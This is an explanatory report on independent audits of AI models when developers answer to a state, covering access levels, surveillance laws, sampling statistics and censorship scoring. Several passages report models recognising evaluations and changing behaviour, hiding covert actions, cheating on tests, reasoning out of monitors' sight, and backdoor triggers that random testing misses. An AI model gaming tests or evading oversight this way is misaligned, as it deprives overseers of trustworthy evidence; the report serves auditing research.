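# Outside audits of AI models and their data handling when developers answer to a state

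## What an outside audit is and how a state can direct an AI developer

An outside audit of an AI model is a check of its developer's claims, systems or practices by people the developer does not employ, using evidence they can test themselves. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks. People either use a hosted service, where the provider or a third party runs the model on its own servers, or download an open-weight model and run it themselves. (The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model responds.) Either way, they take much on trust, including what the model learned from and, with a hosted service, what happens to the questions they type.

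That trust is harder to give when a government has power over the developer. State direction is a government's legal or practical power to make a developer shape its models' outputs, hand over data, or conceal that it has done either. Much of the public argument is about Chinese companies, but American companies are also subject to laws that apply to their models and their users' data.

### Audit, evaluation and verification

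*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between verification, evaluation and audit, terms that people use loosely. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, for instance that a company deletes chats after thirty days. Evaluation means measuring some property of a system or the organisation behind it, such as how often a chatbot declines questions about Taiwan, whether or not anyone has made a claim about it. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims that uses verification, evaluation or both to give other people grounds for confidence. The paper reserves the term "frontier AI auditing" for work with deep access to non-public information. Under the broader definition of an audit, a university group that downloads a model and tests it is also auditing. The broader definition is the useful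 one when a developer will not give outsiders that access.

Under this scheme, auditors check a company against its own policies, the applicable regulations and industry practice. Checking against regulations is a problem when a state directs the developer. If the regulations require the model to avoid a subject, the audit will pass a model that does so, even though this is exactly the behaviour a foreign user wants to know about. An audit report therefore has to state which standard the auditors applied.

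Although a developer knows more about its system than anyone else, Brundage and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on its own report. The developer may not foresee the system's risks, and it is judging the safety of a product it wants to ship. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, make much the same point about commercial priorities. There is some evidence that outsiders help. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the two governments' model-testing bodies, found safety problems before release that developers then fixed.

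State direction is harder to deal with than a commercial motive for secrecy. Fines and reputation can push a company towards candour if it has only a commercial reason to hide something, but they do nothing if the law forbids candour, because a company that received a secret order will then publish the same report as one that never did. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four "AI Assurance Levels" according to how much the auditor takes on trust. They say the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and in January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

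### What the auditor gets to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of access. Black-box access lets the auditor only send inputs and read outputs, as anyone with an account can. An auditor might ask a chatbot about the Tiananmen Square killings in English and in Chinese and compare the replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the full text of the model's reasoning or the probability it assigned to each possible next word. Those probabilities could show an auditor that when a model declined to name a politician, the name was its second most likely output.

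White-box access lets an auditor examine the model's weights and internal activity. The auditor can then look for signs that the model has learned an answer it does not give, or train the model a little further (fine-tuning) and see whether the answer appears. Outside-the-box access covers the developer's documents, training data, code, logs and staff. For example, an auditor could read the written guideline used to teach human raters which answers to mark down.

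Definitions of white-box access vary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes it as typically excluding the training data, while Brundage and colleagues' glossary includes that data. An auditor who reports "white-box access" should therefore state what the access included.

Researchers disagree about how much black-box access, the weakest kind, is worth. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats it as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system, and describes the results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice. That claim is too strong, because it holds only if the public gets the same system the auditor got and the model does not act differently when it can tell that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Casper and colleagues stress that there are far too many possible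 inputs to test, and that black-box testing is unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A developer that knows the test questions can also patch the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Black-box results are therefore good evidence of what a model did when tested, but poor evidence that it will never behave differently.

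*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3. It starts from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term. The access levels describe what the evaluator receives, unlike the assurance levels above, which describe how far to believe the result.

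| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, plus earlier training versions, a version without safety training, the reasoning text, and the option of switching filters off | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), topics included in and excluded from training data, safeguards, the company's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
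| AL2 | AL1 plus word probabilities, sampling controls, filter responses, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | AL1 plus detailed test methods and non-public configuration of tools and data access | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | AL2 plus full internal activity, gradients (which show how changes inside the model affect its output), and direct access to filters | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, how the company selected it, and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that hang on the result |

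Actual audits fell well short of this. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that when they wrote, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. Sometimes the evaluator has to rely on the company's word alone. For example, OpenAI attested to METR, another evaluation group, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

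Charnock and colleagues also designed the levels for a different concern, dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Even AL3 includes nothing on where users' chats go or what a government has requested. Brundage and colleagues' longer list of what a company can show an auditor is more relevant because it includes system logs, staff interviews and correspondence with regulators. Any written record of an official instruction would probably be among these materials.

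### Three powers of a state

The power to shape outputs is the most visible of the three. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values" and bars content that incites subversion of state power. Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model by means such as further training, and report it to the authorities. Compliance can therefore involve changing the model's weights as well as the app. Some services must also pass a security assessment before release.

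The American counterpart works through purchasing. President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", covers language models that federal agencies buy. Its central demand is that developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into outputs (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The order makes an exception for judgments that the user prompted or can readily see, so a developer can defend a judgment by disclosing it. In a memo of 20 October 2026, the Pentagon reminded buyers that compliance is mandatory and supplied contract language to enforce it.

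The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, had softened its own wording a few weeks earlier. Its new contract clause, effective 19 October 2026, drops the ban on ideological judgments and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). But the government keeps the right to test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend its use at any time.

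These instruments are not equivalent, because an American developer can decline the contract and keep serving everyone else, while a Chinese provider has no such option in its home market. Still, a company that sells one model to all its customers may find it cheapest to meet its largest buyer's requirements everywhere. This pressure adds to any promises in the industry accord reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

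In China, the National Intelligence Law (National People's Congress, *中华人民共和国国家情报法*, 2017) gives the state power to obtain data. It was last amended in 2018, and JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家情報法（仮訳）* (2026), a translation that Japan's trade promotion agency updated in March 2026, lists no later amendment. Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 lets intelligence bodies demand that help, and Article 16 lets their officers, with approval and on showing identification, question people and consult or take files. Under Article 28, obstruction can lead to a warning or up to fifteen days' detention, and to prosecution if it amounts to a crime.

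The law has limits on paper, though English-language accounts usually cover only the duty to cooperate. Article 8 requires respect for human rights, Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or leak trade secrets and personal information, and Article 27 gives anyone the right to report abuses. The law does not require a court to approve a demand beforehand.

In the United States, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies require US communications and cloud providers to hand over the communications of non-Americans they believe are abroad. Congress let it lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because the law allows it until the surveillance court's yearly approval expires, on 17 March 2027 according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Providers must still comply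 until then. Some lawmakers worried that companies would use the lapse to fight the demands in court, though McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, found that advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail.

In the American scheme, a court approves the programme for a year but does not approve each target. The dispute in Congress over warrants concerns searches for Americans' communications. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the anoni.net community's digest of official reports, points out that a user in Jakarta or Berlin would gain nothing from a warrant rule.

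A state can also forbid disclosure. In China, the same Article 7 requires everyone to keep secret whatever they learn of intelligence work, and Article 29 punishes leaks of related state secrets on the same scale as obstruction. In the United States, the best-known example is the national security letter, a demand for customer records that the FBI issues without a judge. Under section 2709 of title 18 of the US Code, the FBI can ban the recipient from revealing the letter, and the recipient may challenge the ban in court. The statute applies to communications providers, and whether a company that only runs a chatbot counts as one is arguable. Companies may publish how many letters they receive, but only in broad bands that start at zero, so readers cannot tell whether a company received a few letters or none.

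### A power, its use, and who holds it

None of these texts shows that an official has ever given a particular AI developer an order. Under Article 7, a Chinese company would have little legal ground for refusing one. That is a reason to look for evidence that companies pass on their users' data, but it is not itself such evidence, though people often cite it as proof. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* gives the official estimate of 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, so the agencies plainly use that power on a large scale, but the figure does not show how many of the demands, if any, went to an AI company. The Chinese law does not require anyone to publish statistics, so the lack of them is not evidence either way.

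Ownership is also a poor guide to whether a state can direct a developer. Article 7 binds private firms as much as state-owned ones, and Section 702 covers companies in which the US government holds no shares. A state fund may own a stake in a developer without ever influencing the model's answers. A state's control depends on whether it can give orders to those who hold the weights, the servers and the logs, and these may be different companies in different countries. For example, if a German firm downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it in Frankfurt, the German firm holds the chats, even though the Chinese developer shaped how the model answers.

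Bruce Andrews, an Nvidia executive, urged the US General Services Administration to let obligations in its procurement rules "follow the data, not the model's authorship". The rules now partly do so, as Will reports that the final clause binds subcontractors only if they handle government data. However, the clause also has foreign-control requirements, so a model's origin still matters. Contractors need not pass these requirements down for models whose weights, code and data are all published, but publishing only the weights does not qualify a model for this exemption.

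### What an auditor has to confirm

An auditor of such a developer may face four claims:

- The model behaves as the developer describes, for example by answering political questions without favouring a government.
- The developer trained it on the data it has declared, and not on users' chats or on material that someone selected to slant it.
- Users' data goes only where the privacy policy allows.
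- No undisclosed instruction exists, whether to the model, to the staff or to the company.

The first three are hard, but each gives an auditor something to examine. The fourth is a negative, which no single test can prove.

The easiest version is a hidden instruction inside the model. Suppose an auditor draws *n* prompts at random from some pool and every answer is clean. If the hidden behaviour appears on a fraction *p* of that pool, the chance of seeing nothing is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. A million clean answers thus support the conclusion that fewer than about three prompts in a million set the behaviour off. That is a strong result against a general slant in the answers, but it is close to worthless against a backdoor, because whoever planted it would pick a trigger that nobody types by accident, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows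 about 10^47 different strings of ten. Charnock and colleagues judge backdoors very hard to detect from answers alone, even when the auditor has the full training data.

The instruction could sit outside the model, such as in a filter between the model and the user, where inspecting the weights would not reveal it. It could be a standing order to copy chats from certain accounts, which would not change the model's answers, or a phone call to a manager who is legally barred from mentioning it. It could also arrive just after the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an ordinary audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes.

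No number of clean tests can prove that there are no hidden instructions, though finding one would disprove it. A careful auditor therefore certifies a narrower claim, with a version number and a date, such as that the system prompt on the server matched the published one or that the logs for a given month record no export of chats.

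## Testing a model through its answers alone

In a black-box audit, the auditor counts how many of a model's replies contradict the developer's claim. The auditor needs skill mainly to choose the prompts, judge the replies, and estimate from the count how many of the millions of unchecked replies also contradict the claim.

### Stating the claim and choosing the prompts

Auditors have to define what counts as a failure before they can count failures of a claim like "the model is politically neutral". *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, software used in American criminal justice to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS was unfair because it produced false alarms at different rates for Black and white defendants. The developer answered that it was fair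 because its scores were equally well calibrated for each group. Both could be right about the same data because they defined fairness differently.

"Neutral" is at least as vague a word. An auditor could replace it with a narrower claim: when a user asks a factual question about a serving head of government, the model gives the fact. The model fails if it refuses or leaves the fact out. The auditor should write this definition down before seeing any replies, because it is easy to adjust it afterwards until the model passes or fails. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took this precaution at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, registering their hypotheses in advance and freezing the grading instructions.

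An audit meant to show how often something happens should use a random sample of what people really ask. Prompts chosen for their difficulty are good for finding failures but poor for measuring rates. Williams and colleagues compared the two approaches on disallowed content, in cases where the rate had changed substantially from one OpenAI model to the next. Replaying a random sample of real conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Prompts selected because they had caused trouble before predicted it in 7 of 13, about the same as chance.

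Outsiders do not have the developer's chat logs, so they need a substitute. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free use of OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations, had newer OpenAI models write a new last reply to each, counted 19 kinds of bad reply, and compared the results with the rates in OpenAI's own traffic. For three recent models the estimates were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95 per cent of all estimates were within a factor of eleven.

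An error of that size still lets an auditor tell a common failure from a rare one, but it makes it hard to rank two similar models. Williams and colleagues found that estimates from WildChat identified the better of two OpenAI models only 64 per cent of the time. The errors were about 37 times larger for failures tied to agentic work, in which the model uses tools over many steps. WildChat's users were ChatGPT users, and it is unclear how well their questions represent those of people using another company's model. An auditor of a Chinese app would want a sample of what its users ask, in Chinese, and may have to collect one.

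### Running the prompts and grading the replies

Before starting, the auditor fixes and records everything that could change the replies: the model version, the date, the language, whether web search is on, any system prompt, and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. Small mismatches between the test and real use can make an estimate badly wrong. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while behaving as if it had run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but in real use it did so in 35.2. They attributed most of the error to differences between their test set-up and the live service, even though they worked inside the company that ran both. An outsider is better off testing the public product (through the app, if the claim is about the app), though a provider can change a hosted model without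 notice.

A model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer a question once and refuse it the next time. The auditor therefore asks each question several times to see how stable the behaviour is. But if the model treats a given question the same way every time, asking 300 questions ten times each reveals no more about other possible questions than asking each one once. Charnock and colleagues note that limits on how fast an account can send queries can also leave an evaluator with too few replies for a statistically significant result.

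People can grade a few hundred replies. For tens of thousands, auditors generally have another language model grade them using written instructions, as both OpenAI studies did, but this grader also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags one good reply in a thousand, it will raise about 100 false alarms in 100,000 good replies. A real failure that occurred five times would be hard to find among them, so a person has to read the flagged replies.

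Failures that the grader misses are harder to notice, because nobody looks at the replies it passed. The auditor can have people grade a random sample without seeing the grader's verdicts, or add known failures to the replies and count how many the grader catches. Cheating is another reason to read good results as well as bad ones. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that AISI found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, so a model that appears to have done a hard task may only have exploited a flaw in the test.

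A grader can also be biased towards its own maker. In a separate comparison, Sheahan and Carroll used an OpenAI model to judge 15 models from four companies, including OpenAI, and admitted that it might be "marking its own homework". When they repeated the test with another OpenAI model, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. The ranking therefore depended little on which of the two judges they used, but both came from OpenAI and could share a preference. In an audit for state influence, it would make sense to use graders built in different countries and have people read the replies on which the graders disagree.

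### What a clean result is worth

When *n* random prompts produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate *p* is the solution of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If an audit finds no failures in 3,000 prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. The true rate may well be zero, but if it were above 0.1 per cent, at least 95 in 100 such audits would have caught a failure. For a service that handles 10 million queries a day, the audit result is therefore compatible with up to 10,000 failures a day.

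| Prompts, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at 10 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The third row is roughly the scale of the WildChat study. The fourth is out of reach for most outsiders.

A single failure among the 3,000 prompts would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent. If the grader catches only 80 per cent of failures, the auditor must also divide the bound by 0.8, which raises a bound of 0.1 per cent to 0.125 per cent.

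Comparing two refusal rates takes more data than people expect. If a model refuses 7 per cent of 1,000 questions about one government and 5 per cent of 1,000 questions about another, the gap is two percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval around it runs from just below zero to about four. An auditor who reported only the two percentages would suggest a bias that the data do not establish.

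### Triggers that random prompts miss

Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a trigger, and one ordinary prompt in 100,000 contains it. About 90 per cent of audits using 10,000 random prompts would miss the trigger (0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.90), yet it would come up about 100 times a day on a service that receives 10 million queries a day. An auditor would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of hitting it at least once. By the same formula, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a test of one million. Williams and colleagues name such rare failures as a limit of their own method.

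More prompts help with triggers of this kind, and so do better-targeted ones. Williams and colleagues suggest including more prompts that are likely to cause a failure, then correcting the estimated failure rate for the bias this introduces. If an auditor suspects that the trigger is the name of a certain province and writes the prompts so that one in 100 mentions it, 300 prompts are enough. But this works only if the auditor has guessed correctly what to look for.

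A larger sample does not help against a backdoor. The 3/*n* bound holds only if the audit prompts come from the same pool as the prompts that matter. This is roughly true for an accidental fault, because nobody placed it where the auditor would not look. But a deliberately chosen trigger may not appear in any collection of real conversations. The failure rate in the auditor's pool would then be zero, and 30 million clean replies would correctly show that it is close to zero.

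Instead of a secret phrase, the trigger could be a future date or the name of one organisation that a state wants to mislead. If it is a name, a failure rate of one in 100,000 across all users might mean that nearly every query about that organisation gets a doctored reply, and the average would not show it.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfectly representative set of prompts can mislead if the model behaves differently under test. In Volkswagen's "dieselgate" scandal, which Vadlamani and colleagues mention as a warning about benchmarks, software in the cars recognised emissions tests and cut emissions while they ran. Volkswagen did this deliberately, but language models can become able to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

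This evaluation awareness has grown fast. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research put it at 1 to 2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for some experimental models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which the British institute AISI published on 2 December, gives much higher figures. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 per cent of runs. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that the firm Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek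 V4 Pro, could also tell when they were under evaluation.

These percentages come from different tests and do not form a single trend. A model that considers whether it is being tested may also behave exactly as it would have anyway. Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring whether test awareness affects behaviour. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a judge with access to readings of the model's internal activity scored 43 per cent of audit transcripts as showing test awareness that shaped a concrete choice, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how far the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

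A few experiments measure how a model's behaviour changes when its reasoning mentions being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's o3 hid what it was doing more often when its written reasoning did not mention a test. When the researchers removed passages about being tested, the rate of these covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages into other runs, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

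Outsiders with no special access can run a cruder test of whether a model behaves differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which models tend to cheat and added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57 to 53). peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative, but any auditor can copy the design by running the same prompts with and without a sign that this is a test and reporting the difference in behaviour.

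Knowing that it is being tested does not always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right objective of the test and telling it a wrong one shifted the results strongly in opposite directions. That may explain part of peralice's result, because the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured. This is a concern for auditors of political answers, since a list of 500 questions about one government makes its purpose obvious.

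Auditors can make tests harder for a model to recognise by making them look like ordinary use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, often because of plain clues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones. Mixing sensitive questions into ordinary conversations should therefore help a good deal. Agentic tasks are harder to disguise. OpenAI's researchers disguised them by giving their simulator the original code and records of earlier tool use, which outsiders seldom have.

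Apollo Research thinks that realistic prompts and careful reading are no longer enough, and that evaluators must assume a model's awareness of being tested is always present and materially affects every black-box result. Reading the model's reasoning catches only some of this awareness. In tests of Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, 0.8 per cent of cases showed it in the written text and 6.5 per cent showed it only in the internal activity. The written text may also be getting less complete. 凤凰网 reports AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Apollo Research therefore asks for the full reasoning text, the right to fine-tune, versions with fewer safeguards, and the internal activity itself. It also wants outside evaluators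 to get any tool that a developer uses to suppress test awareness in its own checks.

Apollo Research's business is testing models, and it would benefit from the access it requests, but its caution has also limited its own results. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo, given early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The claim that awareness materially affects *every* black-box result still goes further than the evidence, because Hsu and Arnesen saw no significant change from merely stating that a test was under way. The experiments on o3 and Fable also concern deception and cheating, and neither measured whether a model answers political questions differently when it recognises a test.

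Deeper access would not fully settle the matter. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that any measure of awareness, including one based on internal activity, needs checking against data on behaviour in real use, which outsiders lack. Even evaluators with unusual access disagree. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but differ over whether the reason was better training or awareness of the test.

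### Why auditors still start here

Despite these weaknesses, black-box testing needs nobody's permission, which is a major advantage when the developer answers to a state. A company can refuse to hand over documents, and a government can forbid it to share them. Neither can easily stop a university in another country from sending questions to a public product, although the provider can close accounts or restrict the number of queries. Vadlamani and colleagues list outside researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users as auditors who work with black-box access alone.

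The developer, a competitor or a sceptical government can also repeat the test and dispute the result in detail if the auditor publishes the prompts, settings, replies and grading instructions. This is valuable when people suspect that the auditor, like the developer, serves a state. The developer could use the published prompts to patch the model's answers to them, so it is sensible to hold some back, or to publish the sampling method so that others can draw a fresh set from the same pool.

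The same test works on every developer's product, however secretive the company. Sheahan and Carroll gave their 15 models the same 10,000 prompts without any cooperation from the three rival companies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an automated auditing tool built by Anthropic, a competing laboratory. The two methods used very different prompts but agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may be measuring general quality more than any deep tendency to misbehave.

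Failures are stronger evidence than clean results in this kind of audit. If a developer claims that its model never refuses a certain kind of question, and several independent groups record it refusing one, the claim is false, regardless of the sample size or whether the model detected that it was being tested. How often users encounter the refusal is less certain, because a test can overstate the failure rate as well as understate it. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse under test than in real use.

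## Measuring censorship and state-aligned answers

To test whether a chatbot follows a government's line, auditors usually count how often it repeats the government's official claims, refuses to answer, or leaves out facts that a good answer would contain. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### From a question to a score

An auditor first needs questions whose answers would show political influence. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, drew 145 questions from records of what the Chinese government suppresses: events it censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages it blocked individually. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of the R1 model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, used a language model to write 30 questions on each sensitive topic, worded as an ordinary user might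 ask them.

The choice of questions can change the measured refusal rate more than tenfold. In Pan and Xu's test, DeepSeek refused about 36 per cent of the questions in Chinese. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which used prompts based on Wikipedia articles, it refused only 2.7 per cent in Chinese, close to the 2.4 per cent that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged. But DeepSeek's refusals clustered on subjects such as freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals, and most of the Wikipedia prompts were about other subjects.

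The auditor then asks each question in several languages, since a model may give foreigners and Chinese readers different answers. The China Media Project describes a test by the website SpeechMap.ai that put 50 questions to Chinese models in English, Chinese and Finnish. Finnish served as a control because neither Beijing nor Washington has much of an audience in that language.

Grading the answers is the hardest part. In an invented example, an auditor asks a model, "Why did China and Vietnam fight a war in 1979?" The auditor lists four official talking points: China acted in self-defence, Vietnamese raids started the fighting, China won, and China wanted no Vietnamese territory. The auditor also lists two facts that a good answer needs: China invaded, and Vietnam had just overthrown the Khmer Rouge, China's ally in Cambodia. Four invented answers would score as follows.

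| Answer | Talking points endorsed | Refusal? | Key facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vietnamese raids forced China to fight back in self-defence." | 2 of 4 (50%) | No | 0 of 2 |
| "I cannot discuss this topic." | 0 of 4 | Yes | 0 of 2 |
| "There was a brief border conflict, and relations later improved." | 0 of 4 | No | 0 of 2 |
| "China invaded weeks after Vietnam overthrew its ally, the Khmer Rouge. Beijing calls this self-defence." | 0 of 4 | No | 2 of 2 |

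The average agreement is 12.5 per cent. The refusal and the evasive third answer score the same as the informative fourth, so an auditor who reports only agreement will miss a model that avoids answering. The fourth answer also mentions an official claim without endorsing it, and a careless grader would mark it at 25 per cent, raising the average to almost 19 per cent. Some talking points may also be true. China withdrew within about a month, so a historian might well accept that it wanted no territory.

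Counting refusals can miss censorship. Pan and Xu detected refusals with keywords and a length limit, but *Refusal Steering* (2025) shows Chinese models changing the subject, leaving things out or substituting official narratives, none of which a keyword search reliably catches. Pan and Xu therefore also checked answers for accuracy. A refusal count would miss, for example, one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

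Finally, the auditor asks models from other countries the same questions. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether 12.5 per cent is high, because any model will sometimes agree with a government when it is right.

### CAISI's talking-point scores

American officials and commentators most often quote scores from CAISI, the US government's testing centre. Its "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model agrees with over a set of questions. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American ones.

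*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the 190 questions in CAISI's test, which were in Chinese and English and covered subjects from the Tiananmen Square killings to China's invasion of Vietnam. The American models scored between 1.4 and 3.6 per cent. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on machines it controlled, so their scores reflect the weights and not a filter on DeepSeek's app. The V3.1 figures below are from TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

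| Model | Released | Question set | Agreement in Chinese | Agreement in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Original | 9.3% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | Original | 25.7% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | Original | 12% | 5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Expanded | about 26% | 7% |

In English, the first R1 scored below Remler's range for the American models, so anyone who tested it only in English would have found nothing unusual.

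Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, showed a similar split between languages, agreeing with about a quarter of the talking points in Chinese and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded the questions and the list of talking points for this test, and it warned that the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. If a model averages 12 per cent on 190 questions, the same model would score about 18 per cent after the tester added 100 questions on which it averages 30 per cent. Remler nevertheless describes both reports as using the same 190 questions and treats their results as one series.

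Comparisons within the expanded set are sound because CAISI also ran R1-0528 on it. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as R1-0528 in Chinese and lower in English.

The published scores contradict a claim that has spread in Washington. In August 2026, Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* said CAISI had found alignment "deepening with every new Chinese model across Mandarin, English, and other languages". Remler had said much the same in June. But V3.1, which came out after R1-0528, scored less than half as much in Chinese and about a third as much in English. Qwen3-Next, an Alibaba model also newer than R1-0528, scored around 14 per cent on the expanded set. In December 2025 CAISI still called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. For other languages, one round of low scores in Spanish and Arabic cannot show a trend.

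Later CAISI reports add no evidence for the claim. The May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI described as the most capable Chinese model it had tested, covers capability and cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, covers capabilities, security and safeguards and has no section on censorship. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is about hacking. The data support a sharp rise between two versions of one DeepSeek model, and a wide gap between several Chinese models and the American ones when tested in Chinese.

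### Refusals and the country in the question

Pan and Xu's peer-reviewed study, which does not depend on anyone's list of talking points, put 145 questions to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10 to 60 per cent of the time, and the five American models 0 to 2.8 per cent. The gap in accuracy was smaller, with 8 to 22 per cent of the Chinese models' answers completely inaccurate, against 6 to 10 per cent of the American models'. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, including BaiChuan, which refused 60 per cent of the time, so the study is a better guide to the early Chinese chatbots than to those now in use.

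A high refusal rate may also just reflect a model's general caution. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by comparing refusals of political requests with refusals of equally harmful non-political ones. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests, but the study covered only eight models. About a quarter of the 70 possible ways to assign the labels "Chinese" and "American" to them produced a difference at least as large (p = 0.243). Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini reduced the difference to −0.9 points.

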